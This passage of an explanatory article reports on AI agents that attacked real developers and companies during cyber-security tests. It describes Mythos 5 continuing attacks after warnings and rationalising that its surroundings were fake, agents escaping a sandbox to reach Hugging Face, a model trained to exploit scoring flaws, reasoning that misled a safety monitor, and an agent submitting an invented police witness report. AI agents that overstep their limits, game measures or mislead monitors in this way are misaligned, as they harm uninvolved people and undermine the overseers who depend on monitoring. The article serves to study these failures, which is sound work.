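Excerpts in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* show that the agent considered whether its surroundings were real and thought that the year was probably 2026 and GitHub probably genuine. It still treated the developers as part of the exercise. In the earlier incident, Mythos 5 had used the date to argue that everything was simulated. Here it got the date right but found another reason to continue, as one would expect if it had decided to continue first and found reasons afterward.

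Replays of the AISI run suggest that warning an agent about real people works better before an attack than during it. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's replays. The figure fell to 13 per cent when the company edited the agent's notes beforehand to warn that real people could be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the agent abandoned it in only 2 per cent of replays, rising to 5 per cent when it was given explicit proof that it was dealing with real developers.

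Anthropic had found the same effect, which it calls momentum, in the earlier run. It inserted a reminder into replays of that run that Mythos 5 must leave every system outside its task alone. The agent stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55 per cent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40 per cent after three turns. It never stopped without a reminder. An agent like this can understand a correction and fail to act on it a few steps later, so reading its surroundings accurately once may not protect it for long.

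AISI's own tests had more worrying results than Anthropic's. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the institute found Mythos 5 continued even after repeated messages that its targets were real people with no part in the exercise. When asked whether continuing would cause harm, it often acknowledged the risk and then continued. The results may differ because of where the warnings appeared, since Anthropic had written its most effective one into the agent's own notes. If AISI's result holds, false belief explains even less of this attack than of the earlier one.

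### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents seem to have failed in a different way earlier in July, when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software and data. According to Anthropic, they escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems, whereas the Claude agents had used a connection that was already open. Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the attack, in which it told each agent that it was in a test and that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count as a solution. None of Anthropic's released agents carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to exploit flaws in scoring did so in 38 per cent of runs. That version had the wrong goal rather than the wrong facts. Like the reservoir staff waiting for wind, it pursued the measure, and better knowledge of its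 surroundings would only have helped it do so. The simulation makes the same fault a plausible explanation for the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, but it cannot show that this was the cause.

### What the records leave open

An agent's written reasoning is part of its output, and it may omit what drove an action or supply a reason afterwards. Anthropic therefore also used tools that translate a network's internal activity into words. Mythos 5's written reasoning referred to a simulation at 234 actions, and at 44 of them the translation contained a sign that the environment was real. The company treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false explanations. It also found that some of the tools' descriptions of the agent "building a justification" might only describe the written reasoning, which did argue for continuing.

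An agent's written reasoning can also mislead its supervisor. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 record to a monitor, a language model that reviews agents' work and flags dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. The agent's claim to be in a simulation had misled the monitor too.

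Replays are also limited because each one starts from a record that already contains the agent's earlier misconduct, which may encourage more. Anthropic therefore also built complete simulated exercises that could be solved only by leaving the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer agents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The older Opus 4.7 did so in only 22 per cent, so the results don't show steady improvement from one generation to the next. Whenever the agents did harm, they had written that at least part of the situation was fake. They were right, so the experiment could not reproduce the false belief it was meant to study.

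The main accounts come from Anthropic, the company whose agents did the damage. None of the organisations in the July report had detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*. Anthropic's September assessment is more credible because it went against the company's interest in calling the failures operational. Anthropic has also published the record of the Mythos 5 run so that others can check its interpretation. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to records and staff. AISI's findings come from outside the company, but they concern a different incident, in AISI's own tests.

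The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts more weight on the test environments than on the agents. It points out that all four incidents happened in exercises from one supplier and calls them a supply chain problem. This view has some merit. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents also broke into a real website that shared a fictional company's name, again in a test by Irregular. A sealed environment would have prevented all of these intrusions. But the supplier's error explains only why the agents could reach real systems, not why Mythos 5 ignored signs that would have stopped a more careful agent, or why it behaved in much the same way in AISI's exercise.

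None of these reports gives a rate at which agents misjudge their surroundings in ordinary work. Dividing the seven runs in the four incidents by the 481 million records would be meaningless, because most of those records offered no similar chance to go wrong. AISI's 9 runs in 43 are a better guide to Mythos 5, though only for a hacking exercise with an open connection and the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the agent to attack anything. Milder errors do occur in ordinary use. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, told to perform example tasks on random web pages, found a police form about an unsolved killing and submitted an invented witness report. The tip was marked as spam, so the police did not investigate it.
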